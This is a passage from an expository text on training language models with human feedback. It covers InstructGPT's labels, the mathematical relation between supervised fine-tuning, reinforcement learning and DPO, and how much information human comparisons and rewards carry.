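The first row slightly overstates how much the contractors wrote, because the researchers made several training examples from some of the contractors' instructions. The second row understates the number of labels. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the contractors' rankings supplied between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before the researchers dropped any ties.

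In the reinforcement-learning step, the policy produced about 256,000 outputs, roughly eight per prompt. This was similar to the number of outputs the contractors had ranked for the reward model, which was between 133,000 and 299,000. In the Atari experiments, by contrast, people saw a fraction of 1% of the behaviour. Here the reward model served more to apply the labels to new text than to extend a small number of labels to many outputs. As the policy changed, it produced text that the contractors had never seen, and the reward model could score it immediately.

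The reward model correctly predicted the preferences of the contractors in its training data 72.4% of the time, about as often as the contractors agreed with one another (72.6%). Its accuracy fell only to 69.6% for contractors whose rankings it had not learned from, so the preferences it learned were not just the quirks of particular contractors. The contractors were still far from a random sample of people, because OpenAI had selected them partly for how well their rankings agreed with the researchers' own.

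The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. A second group, who had produced no training data, favoured InstructGPT by similar margins. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. GPT-3 was a base model, so it often failed to treat a prompt as a request. When the researchers added examples of following instructions to its prompt, the preference for InstructGPT fell from 85% to 71%, although GPT-3's parameters had not changed. Some of what people liked in InstructGPT was already within GPT-3's abilities, so the first comparison does not show that a few tens of thousands of human judgements were worth more than 100 times as many parameters.

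Comparing InstructGPT with the supervised model better isolates what the later steps contributed. About 73% of the time, contractors preferred the full InstructGPT to a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts this rate for a gap of one point. The gain came from the rankings and the reinforcement learning together, and this experiment can't show how much each contributed.

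Some of InstructGPT's abilities extended well beyond the labels. More than 96% of the training data was in English, yet the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages and could answer questions about computer code. But reinforcement learning also made it worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The contractors had not asked for these losses, which were a side effect of optimising for something else. The researchers greatly reduced them by mixing in ordinary pretraining updates, which use unlabelled text.

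The contractors were also less closely involved in the model's training than people were in the backflip experiment. Most of the outputs they ranked came from models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, and few came from models already trained with reinforcement learning, so the contractors were mostly judging what the model wrote before their judgements had changed it.

### Human comparisons in 2025 and 2026

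Developers have since tried to keep comparisons closer to the model's current behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that they prefer to collect comparisons on outputs from a recent version of the model, or at least from the same family. Meta collected data for its Llama 2 model in 14 rounds. A small contract with a data company might cost about $500,000 and deliver weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer would hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. This restores some of the back-and-forth of shaping, but it happens over weeks and through a supplier, whereas a TAMER trainer would see a response within minutes.

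People made all the comparisons behind the backflip in 2017 and InstructGPT in 2022, but it is now harder to establish how many comparisons come from people. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most model providers still depend heavily on RLHF but disclose little about how they do it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI-generated preferences in the latest models. As of 2026, no open model came with all of its human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. Many teams new to the method skip human data and use AI feedback or a reward model that someone else trained.

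Comparisons made by a language model can easily replace human ones, because the reward-model loss requires only a pair of outputs and a choice between them. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares the two kinds of data. It uses one language model to write pairs of answers and another, Qwen-3-32B, to pick the better one. The resulting dataset has the same structure as one that Anthropic collected from people.

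People are still involved in the process. Some companies show ordinary chatbot users two answers and ask which they prefer, although the companies may use these choices only for evaluation. Paid human work increasingly consists of writing prompts and doing tasks at the limit of what models can do.

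## Where the two methods are mathematically the same and where they differ

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both make some of a language model's outputs more likely and others less likely. Their update formulas are so similar that researchers often treat supervised fine-tuning as a special case of reinforcement learning.

### The two gradients

In supervised fine-tuning, an annotator supplies an answer *y*\* to the prompt *x*, and the optimiser moves the parameters in the direction that makes this answer more probable:

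$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x).$$

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer *y*, and the optimiser moves the parameters by

$$A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x).$$

The advantage, *A*, is the answer's reward minus the average reward the model earns for that prompt. As with letter C, its sign determines whether the answer becomes more or less probable.

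This formula, the policy gradient, follows from the goal of maximising the average reward. For a single prompt, the average reward is the sum of π(*y*|*x*)·*r*(*x*, *y*) over all possible answers. Changing the parameters changes only the probabilities, not the rewards. The gradient of a probability π equals π times the gradient of log π, so the gradient of the average reward is also an average over the model's own answers. A program can therefore estimate it by sampling a few answers from the model and scoring them. Using the advantage instead of the raw reward makes the estimate less noisy. It doesn't change the estimate's average, because the probabilities always add up to one.

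Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" with Sydney 70% of the time, Canberra 20% and Melbourne 10%. In reinforcement learning, a program gives Canberra a reward of 1 and the other cities 0, so the average reward is 0.2. The table shows how a step of size 1 changes the score for each answer.

| Update | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, annotator supplies "Canberra" | +0.80 | −0.70 | −0.10 |
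| Reinforcement, model answers "Canberra" | +0.64 | −0.56 | −0.08 |
| Reinforcement, model answers "Sydney" | +0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 |
| Reinforcement, model answers "Melbourne" | +0.04 | +0.14 | −0.18 |
| Reinforcement, average over the model's answers | +0.16 | −0.14 | −0.02 |

A single reinforcement-learning step can raise the score of a wrong answer more than that of the right one. When the model answers "Melbourne", the score for Sydney rises more than the score for Canberra, because the reward only indicates that Melbourne was wrong. The average step, though, moves the scores in exactly the same direction as supervised fine-tuning. It is a fifth as large because the model gives the right answer a fifth of the time. If the model were right once in a thousand attempts, the average step would be a thousandth as large, and a developer might wait a long time for any progress.

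*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to a policy gradient in which the model earns a reward of 1/π(*y*\*|*x*) for reproducing the supplied answer and nothing for any other answer. In the example, Canberra would earn 5 points instead of 1, which makes up for the factor of a fifth. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) instead gives every demonstration a constant advantage of 1. Both descriptions are correct, because the weight is 1 if the answers come from the annotator and 1/π if we imagine that the model has to produce them itself.

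The second description shows that supervised fine-tuning pulls the model hardest towards text it would almost never have written. Jiang and colleagues describe a proposed remedy that multiplies each token's loss by the token's predicted probability, which counteracts the implied reward.

Developers can also combine the two updates. Lv and colleagues start from the single objective of earning a high average reward while staying close to a set of demonstrations. Its gradient is the sum of a policy gradient on the model's own answers and a supervised gradient on the demonstrations. Their algorithm switches between the two depending on how often the model's own attempts succeed. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 7 points higher than with the best alternative they tested.

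### What the equivalence leaves out

The two updates match in the Australian example because only one answer is right, but a condolence letter has many good versions. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the version the annotator wrote, whereas reinforcement learning raises the probability of any version that scores above average, and does so more often for versions the model already tends to write.

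The equivalence also does not account for who produced the output. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies all training methods after pretraining by who produces the outputs. In off-policy learning, they come from somewhere other than the current model, such as an annotator, another model or an earlier version. In on-policy learning, the current model writes them. Off-policy learning can introduce behaviour that the model would not reliably produce by itself, while on-policy learning improves its behaviour in the situations it actually gets into. For example, a model that learns to write letters only from demonstrations practises continuing good openings but not recovering from its own clumsy ones.

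Supervised fine-tuning has no negative examples. It lowers the probability of a wrong answer, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia, only because the probabilities must add up to one, and it would lower the probability of a good alternative for the same reason. Reinforcement learning can lower the probability of a particular answer because that answer scored badly.

The weights also change during reinforcement learning. A mediocre letter may score above the average early in training, so the optimiser makes it more probable. Once the model writes better letters, the same letter falls below the average and the optimiser makes it less probable. In supervised fine-tuning, a mediocre demonstration keeps its weight of 1 as long as it stays in the dataset.

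An annotator who writes a demonstration chooses the output *y*\* itself. When annotators compare outputs for a reward model, the language model generates the text, and their comparisons influence only the weight *A*.

### Preference training without reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a language model directly to annotators' comparisons, depends on the exact solution to RLHF's KL-penalised objective. For one prompt, that objective is

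$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Consider the policy

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where *Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

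Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π\* are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π\*.

The best possible policy is therefore the reference model with each output's probability raised or lowered according to its reward. An output that the reference model could never produce still has a probability of zero. Developers can't calculate this policy directly, because *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible output, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵⁰ outputs of 100 tokens. Instead, they use reinforcement learning to approach the solution by trial and error.

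Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid the sum. The Bradley–Terry formula, which predicts an annotator's choice, uses only the difference between two rewards. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so *Z*(*x*) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore replace the reward model in the usual loss with the language model's own probabilities. If ρ(*y*) stands for π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*|*x*) divided by π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*), which is how many times as probable training has made output *y*, the loss becomes

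$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right].$$

As before, *y*<sub>w</sub> is the preferred output and *y*<sub>l</sub> is the other. DPO minimises this loss on a fixed set of comparisons, and the language model generates no outputs during training.

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has so far made letter A ten times as probable as it was under the reference model, and letter B a tenth as probable. The implied difference in reward is 0.1 × ln 100, or 0.46, which corresponds to a 61% chance that the annotator prefers A. If the annotator chose A, the optimiser raises the probability of A and lowers that of B with a weight proportional to 0.39. If the annotator chose B, it does the opposite with a weight proportional to 0.61. In both cases the weight is proportional to the gap between the prediction and the target, and the update applies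 directly to the language model. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler version without the weight could make the model's text degenerate.

DPO therefore has negative examples and changing weights, like reinforcement learning, but it learns from a fixed set of outputs, like supervised fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues class its usual form as an off-policy method. In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat RLHF at summarising posts and answering single questions.

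### The case of text-davinci-002

In 2022, researchers outside OpenAI noticed that its language model text-davinci-002 was strangely repetitive. For example, when they asked it for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97. They called this mode collapse and attributed it to RLHF, because OpenAI had described the InstructGPT models as trained with that method. The explanation spread widely, and few people questioned it for months.

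It was wrong about how OpenAI had trained the model. OpenAI had mentioned in a side note that it trained the InstructGPT models available to customers with a slightly different method, using the same human feedback data. The company later disclosed that it had trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that annotators had rated 7 out of 7, the top score.

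A human rating normally grades an output, but here OpenAI used ratings to select outputs for training. In the policy gradient, outputs rated 7 had a weight of 1 and all others had a weight of 0. The optimiser then treated the selected outputs exactly like demonstrations, although no person had written them.

A 2023 follow-up added text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and the base model behind both it and its predecessor. The follow-up measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability evenly over many options and low when it concentrates on a few. The researchers used four prompts that called for a random number, two from the original investigation and two that imitated a computer session. The RLHF model did not share its predecessor's tendency to answer 97 so often, and the base model was not consistently more varied than the other two across the four prompts.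 The researchers suggested that the KL penalty might have kept the RLHF model closer to the base model's variety, since ordinary supervised fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

The comparison did not rule out that RLHF makes models repetitive. It measured only the probabilities of a single number, and a model can choose among many words at each step and still write the same kind of poem every time. One experienced user objected that text-davinci-003's poems were much more alike than text-davinci-002's. The source of the original problem also remained unclear, because the top-rated outputs came mostly from models that OpenAI had already trained further, and some of those may have been RLHF models whose repetitiveness text-davinci-002 learned to imitate. One person who had spread the RLHF explanation later called the model's training method an unquestioned assumption, which may have seemed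 confirmed because nobody contradicted it.

### Learning rules and memorising examples

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) later compared the methods under controlled conditions, starting with an 11-billion-parameter model that could process text and images. After initial supervised fine-tuning, the researchers gave one copy of the model more supervised fine-tuning and another copy reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each.

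In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In another task, the model followed directions through city streets. In training, it answered with compass directions such as "north", but in the test it had to use relative ones such as "left". The researchers also tested it on cards of a different colour and on routes in other cities. The table gives the scores as percentages.

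| Test | Before | After more supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, new values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, new values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, new directions, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, new directions, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards, new colour, images | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation, new cities, images | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

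Reinforcement learning improved every score, while further supervised fine-tuning lowered them all. Each prompt included the new rules, so a model that had learned to read and apply the rules could have handled the change.

The contrast was less clear-cut than the paper's title suggests. Reinforcement learning failed completely on the base model without any supervised fine-tuning, because the model rambled and the program could not find an answer to reward. It also failed to repair a model that had already had too much supervised fine-tuning. Part of the benefit came from letting the model try again after the program had checked its answer. On the text version of the card game, reinforcement learning raised the score under the new rule by 5.99 points with ten attempts, but by only 0.48 with a single attempt.

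Better data can also narrow the gap. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering supervised fine-tuning examples so that models generalise better. It also cites evidence that relatively small models sometimes reason better after supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers than after reinforcement learning. The poor results in Chu and colleagues' experiments therefore can't be inherent to the supervised loss.

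In Chu and colleagues' experiments, a program calculated the rewards and no annotator judged the outputs, so the results bear only indirectly on human feedback. A reward model's scores are less reliable than a program's check of whether an arithmetic expression using four numbers equals 24.

### Keeping old abilities

Further training can also damage what a model already knows. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested them on unrelated tasks. Reinforcement learning left old abilities almost unchanged as performance on the new task improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new task only by losing old abilities, and in mathematics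 even small gains came with sharp losses. The rewards were again automatic and depended only on success or failure.

To find out why, the researchers ran a much smaller test. They trained a network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd by outputting a digit, and any digit of the right kind counted as correct. If the network already tends to output "4" for an image of a 4, reinforcement learning can simply strengthen that answer. A supervised label might instead require "0", which is also correct but requires a larger change to the network. The researchers measured this change as the KL divergence between the original and the trained model on the new task. A curve based on that number alone accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the networks forgot about a second task, recognising clothes. In the language models, it accounted for 71%.

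Shenfeld and colleagues then tested which part of reinforcement learning was responsible. They trained models on the chemistry task with four methods:

| Method | Who wrote the outputs | Negative examples | Old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, a standard policy-gradient method | The model itself | Yes | Better preserved |
| Training on the model's own correct answers | The model itself | No | Better preserved |
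| Supervised fine-tuning | An outside source | No | Less well preserved |
| SimPO, an offline preference method | An outside source | Yes | Less well preserved |

The source of the outputs mattered, but negative examples made little difference. This finding contradicted another research group, which had attributed the advantage to negative examples. Training on the model's own correct answers is effectively supervised fine-tuning, since the program discards the wrong answers and gives each right one a weight of 1.

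Supervised fine-tuning can preserve more of a model's old ability than reinforcement learning does if the labels avoid unnecessary changes. It did so in the digit test, where the researchers calculated the set of correct labels closest to the network's existing answers. An annotator could hardly write such labels by hand, because that requires knowing the model's probabilities. The researchers tested only small and medium-sized models and could not explain why a larger divergence causes more forgetting.

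### A test with human preferences

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct evidence about human feedback. The reward model is trained only on the annotators' comparisons, so using it to score new outputs from the language model adds no new human judgements. The paper proves that RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policy under idealised conditions, mainly that the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of preferences.

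They then compared the two approaches on human preferences between summaries of online posts. The offline version applied DPO directly to the comparisons. The online version first trained a reward model on the same comparisons. The language model then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO was applied to the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries. Everything else, including the loss and the settings, was the same.

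With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the human data. Online training could also improve a model already trained with DPO, without any new human labels. Both versions used a supervised loss, so the advantage did not depend on a policy-gradient formula. As in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, the gain appeared when the model trained on its own outputs.

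Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of training prompts by adding more posts to summarise barely helped. They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If so, a reward model can learn to judge from relatively few comparisons, and online training only has to search among models that score well under a simple reward model, whereas DPO has to learn to write directly from the same comparisons.

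This explanation predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers tested this in two ways. When they limited summaries to two words, online training improved the win rate by at most about 1 point. When they scored summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with a particular reference summary, online training brought no improvement, since a good judge would have to know the reference and could copy it. They also found that reward models much smaller than the model writing the summaries selected summaries almost as well as larger ones.

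The evidence is limited because GPT-4o, not people, judged the summaries in the main comparison and supplied the preferences for the two-word test. Swamy and colleagues describe their explanation as the one they found the least evidence against. Still, their result separates the human comparisons from the program's use of them, which the phrase "human feedback" tends to combine. The same comparisons produced clearly different models depending on whether the program used them once, on fixed outputs, or used them to keep grading new ones.

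Zhao and colleagues note that supervised fine-tuning can add abilities or refine existing ones, and that reinforcement learning with strong guidance can help a model reach solutions it would almost never have found unaided. It would therefore be too simple to say that supervised fine-tuning adds abilities and reinforcement learning only refines them. Jiang and colleagues surveyed applications from 2023 to 2025 and found that developers increasingly combined the two methods.

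### Rothschild and Sutton on supervised learning

If the two updates are closely related, supervised learning might be the more basic idea. Rothschild argues that it underlies a wide range of modern AI systems, which differ mainly in how much work it takes to generate the feedback. Pretraining on text takes almost no such work, because the text supplies its own labels. For an image generator, engineers add random noise to a picture and train a network to predict that noise, which serves as the label.

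Chess is harder, because the final result doesn't show which moves were good. Temporal-difference learning trains a network to predict, from each position, how well the game will go. The target is either the final result or the network's own estimate a few moves later. Rothschild thinks this turns learning to act well into learning to predict well, which supervised learning can do.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, takes nearly the opposite position. In a podcast interview in September 2025, he said that "supervised learning is not something that happens in nature." He argued that squirrels learn all about the world without going to school, and that even if people learn that way in school, this is a special case that reveals little about learning in general.

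Rothschild accepts that Sutton is probably right about supervised learning in the literal sense, since animals in nature don't get labelled examples. But animals may create their own targets. On one theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and learns from its errors, so what it senses next serves as the label. Dopamine signals in mammals also track the difference between expected and actual reward, much as temporal-difference learning does.

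The disagreement depends largely on what counts as supervision. Sutton means a teacher who provides the right answer. Rothschild includes any target that lets a learner measure and correct its errors, whether the target comes from a person, a text or the learner itself. Rothschild even defines supervised learning as learning driven by "evaluative feedback", the term reinforcement-learning textbooks use for rewards to distinguish them from labels.

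Rothschild's main example of reinforcement learning is game playing, and the argument applies unevenly to RLHF. It fits the reward model perfectly, because the annotators' choices are its labels. It fits the language model less well, because when the model in the Australian example answered "Melbourne", the update had no correct answer to move it towards. One can always rewrite that update as supervised learning with unusual weights, but Rothschild warns that almost any learning problem can be recast this way and that doing so shows little. The new form matters only if it makes learning feasible in practice. DPO does this, although Swamy and colleagues' experiments suggest that it loses some of the benefit of training on new outputs.

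The two positions also lead to different views of annotators. On Sutton's account, someone who writes demonstrations gives a model help that animals don't get, while someone who rates its answers provides something closer to the rewards and punishments animals learn from. On Rothschild's account, annotators are one of many sources of targets, and the learning mechanism is the same when a web page or a program supplies the targets instead.

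## How much information human labels carry

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) suggested building a machine with a mind like a child's and then educating it. Turing had taught one simple machine a few things using rewards and punishments, but thought these methods could at best be part of teaching. Turing wrote that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil "does not exceed the total number of rewards and punishments applied".

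Turing's example was a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by asking yes-or-no questions, with a blow for every "no", and who would be very sore by the end. Turing therefore wanted a second, "unemotional" channel. A teacher could use rewards and punishments to train a machine to obey orders in some language, then give it orders through this channel. The machine would then need far fewer of both.

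Annotators today give little more than a reward or a punishment when they compare two chatbot answers, but they can use the full range of language when they write a demonstration.

### Counting bits

Information theory measures this difference in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers can single out one of about a million (2²⁰) possibilities. In general, picking one of *N* equally likely options conveys log₂ *N* bits.

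When the options are not equally likely, a more surprising answer conveys more information. If the learner gave an answer a probability of *p*, the answer conveys −log₂ *p* bits. This is the cross-entropy loss from the photograph example measured in bits, where one bit equals a loss of 0.69. A model that already gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 gets only about 0.014 bits from the label "cat".

A single comparison can convey more than one bit, but the average can't exceed one. In the condolence letter example, the reward model assigned a 73% probability to the annotator choosing B. Choosing B conveys 0.45 bits and choosing A conveys 1.89, which gives an average of 0.84 if the prediction is accurate. The average reaches one bit only when the model assigns each letter a probability of 50%.

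An annotator can rank *K* outputs in *K*! different orders, so a ranking conveys at most log₂ *K*! bits. For three or more outputs, this is less than one bit per pair, because some comparisons follow from others. If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A must rank above C.

The information in a demonstration is the total surprise of its tokens. In "It is Canberra", the model gave the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, so they carry 1, 0.32 and 2.32 bits. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article from the American AI company Thinking Machines, gives a typical figure of about one bit per token for language-model training data. The table is based on a slightly higher figure.

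| Label | Upper limit in bits |
|---|---|
| Comparison of two outputs | 1 |
| Ranking of 4 outputs | 4.6 |
| Choice among 1,000 categories | 10 |
| Ranking of 9 outputs | 18.5 |
| Demonstration of 200 tokens, at 1.5 bits per token | 300 |

Even a very large set of labels can carry little information relative to the number of parameters in the model. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, from 2012, describes a network with 60 million parameters trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The labels contained at most 13 million bits, or 1.6 megabytes, which is about a fifth of a bit per parameter.

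Labels can carry a lot of information without being useful. A model gradually learns to predict true labels, so they convey less than the maximum, whereas random labels stay unpredictable. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with 50,000 small photographs, the random labels contained about 166,000 bits, more than the true ones, but none of that information helped to classify other photographs.

### The labels behind InstructGPT

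For InstructGPT's reward model, contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each of 33,207 prompts. The rankings would contain at most 152,000 bits (19 kilobytes) if they had always ranked four outputs, and at most 613,000 bits (77 kilobytes) if they had always ranked nine. Ouyang and colleagues also encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality, which raises these limits to about 26 and 94 kilobytes. The lowest limit, 152,000 bits, is slightly less than the storage of the Manchester computer in 1950, which Turing put at about 165,000 bits.

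The largest InstructGPT model had 175 billion parameters, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is several million times as much as the rankings, so the contractors' preferences can account for at most a tiny share of the information in the finished model. Still, 77 kilobytes is about 13,000 words of plain English, enough for a detailed manual on how to answer questions.

Disagreement among annotators reduces the useful information in each comparison. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, the rate expected if each matched a shared standard on 84% of pairs and erred independently, with errors equally likely on every pair. Under those assumptions, a comparison would convey only about 0.36 bits about the shared standard.

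The demonstrations were fewer but contained about as much information. They averaged 38 tokens for prompts the contractors wrote and 88 for prompts from customers, or roughly 555,000 tokens across the 12,725 training examples. At 1 to 1.5 bits per token, that is 69 to 104 kilobytes. The true figure is probably lower because some examples overlap.

The contractors also rated each output from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violence or gave harmful advice. The reward model's loss used only their rankings of the outputs.

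The reinforcement-learning step then scored 256,000 new outputs without adding any human information. Since the reward model calculates its scores, no number of them can contain more information about the contractors' preferences than the rankings did, which follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. The scores also contained other information from the model's earlier training. Ouyang and colleagues had built the reward model from a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 already trained on several public datasets, including science and reading-comprehension questions.

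### One bit per attempt

If rewards convey so little, what a model learns from them should fit in very few parameters. Thinking Machines tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. A language model consists mostly of large matrices, or grids of numbers. For each one, LoRA trains two narrow matrices and adds their product to it. Ordinary fine-tuning of a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 1, LoRA's smallest setting, the narrow matrices are a single column and a single row, which together contain 8,192 numbers. For a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, rank-1 LoRA adds about 3 million parameters in total.

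Thinking Machines argues that supervised learning provides information in proportion to the number of tokens, while policy-gradient methods provide about one bit per episode (one complete attempt at a task), however long the episode is. A policy-gradient update multiplies the advantage by the gradient for the model's own output. Because the model wrote that output before it received a reward, the gradient contains no information about which outputs earn rewards. That information comes only from the advantage, a single number that conveys at most log₂ *n* bits if it can take only *n* different values.

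A grade of right or wrong often provides well below one bit of information. The model that named Australia's capital correctly 20% of the time gets an average of 0.72 bits from a grade, but 2.32 bits from an annotator who supplies "Canberra". If it were right once in a thousand attempts, it would get about 0.01 bits from a grade and 10 from the annotator, and if it were never right, it would learn nothing from grades.

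In one experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards supplied 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. By the same calculation, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero received 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million attempts. Earlier research had found that neural networks can store about two bits per parameter, so a rank-1 addition of 3 million parameters could store about 6 million bits, far more than the first experiment's rewards supplied.

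The results matched the prediction. In reinforcement learning on two sets of mathematics problems, rank-1 LoRA performed as well as training all the parameters. In supervised fine-tuning on large datasets, low-rank LoRA matched full training at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks, which suggests that it had run out of capacity. The rewards in the reinforcement learning experiments came from a program that checked the final answer, not from annotators, so the findings apply to human feedback only to the extent that rewards from a reward model work in the same way.

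Other researchers have disputed the figure of one bit. Thinking Machines concedes that the limit may apply only to policy gradients, because an algorithm that also learned to predict its environment could extract more from each attempt. Developers can also grade the intermediate steps. If a program marked each of 1,000 tokens as right or wrong, the marks on a single answer could convey up to 1,000 bits. A reward model's score can also convey more than one bit, since it can take many values, but the part of that information that comes from humans can't exceed what their comparisons contained.

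For simple right-or-wrong rewards, one bit per attempt may instead be an overestimate. Suppose a problem has one right answer and the model makes 32 attempts. The rewards can show only which of up to 32 different answers is right, or that none is. That makes at most 33 possibilities, or about 5 bits instead of 32. By this count, the 10,000 problems supplied at most about 50,000 bits.

### Few bits and large effects

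According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an hour of reinforcement learning gives a model a thousand to a million times less information than an hour of pretraining. Reinforcement learning still often improves a language model greatly within a few hundred steps, so the number of bits can't be all that matters.

One explanation is that most of the bits in a text are irrelevant to the developer's goal. A model trained to predict the text has to learn every detail of its wording, such as whether each sentence begins with "It" or "The". A reward contains very little information, but all of it is about success at the task.

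In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how little a model needs to store. Their method, TinyLoRA, fixes a set of random changes to a model's matrices in advance and trains only how much of each change to apply. Many matrices can share these amounts, so the method can train as few as one parameter. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7.6 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The table gives its accuracy on other problems of the same kind.

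| Trained parameters | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 83% | 91% |
| 120 | 84% | 95% |

Thirteen parameters of 16 bits each take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The model made about 90,000 attempts during training and received an automatic reward for each, but at most 208 bits of information from those rewards can have ended up in the model.

Morris and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning separates relevant features from irrelevant ones. Over many attempts, whatever leads to right answers keeps earning rewards, while the effects of accidental differences in wording cancel out. Demonstrations don't show which of their features matter, so the optimiser has to fit all of them, and 13 parameters are too few for that. The supervised answers in this experiment came from an outside source, and the researchers note that the results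 might differ if the model trained on its own answers.

Some of the gain in the table may also have come from learning the expected answer format. In a second experiment with different settings, the same untrained model already scored 88.2% on these problems, and training 13 parameters raised the score only to 91.8%. The gain was much larger on harder problems from a 2023 mathematics competition, where the score rose from 30% to 54.5%. Training every parameter raised it to 62.5%.

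A 208-bit change can strengthen or redirect an ability a model already has, but it is too small to contain a complex new one, such as English or arithmetic. The Qwen model already had most of the ability it needed, and Morris and colleagues suspect that it had seen similar problems in pretraining.

The simulated backflip shows another way for a few bits to have a large effect. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) puts the human contribution at about 900 bits, or 113 bytes. The robot began by moving at random, so the comparisons could not have brought out an existing skill. The comparisons specified the goal, and the robot learned to reach it through about 70 hours of simulated practice. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which was roughly 200 characters long and produced a less elegant flip.

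### Who chooses the examples

Counting the bits in labels leaves out the choice of what to label. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) illustrates why that choice matters with a learner that has to find a threshold between 0 and 1. Numbers below the threshold are labelled "no", and all others are labelled "yes". Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the learner has to locate it to within ε = 0.001.

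| Who chooses the numbers | Labels required | With ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (they are random) | About 1/ε | About 1,000 |
| The learner | About log₂(1/ε) | About 10 |
| A teacher who knows the threshold | 2 | 2 |

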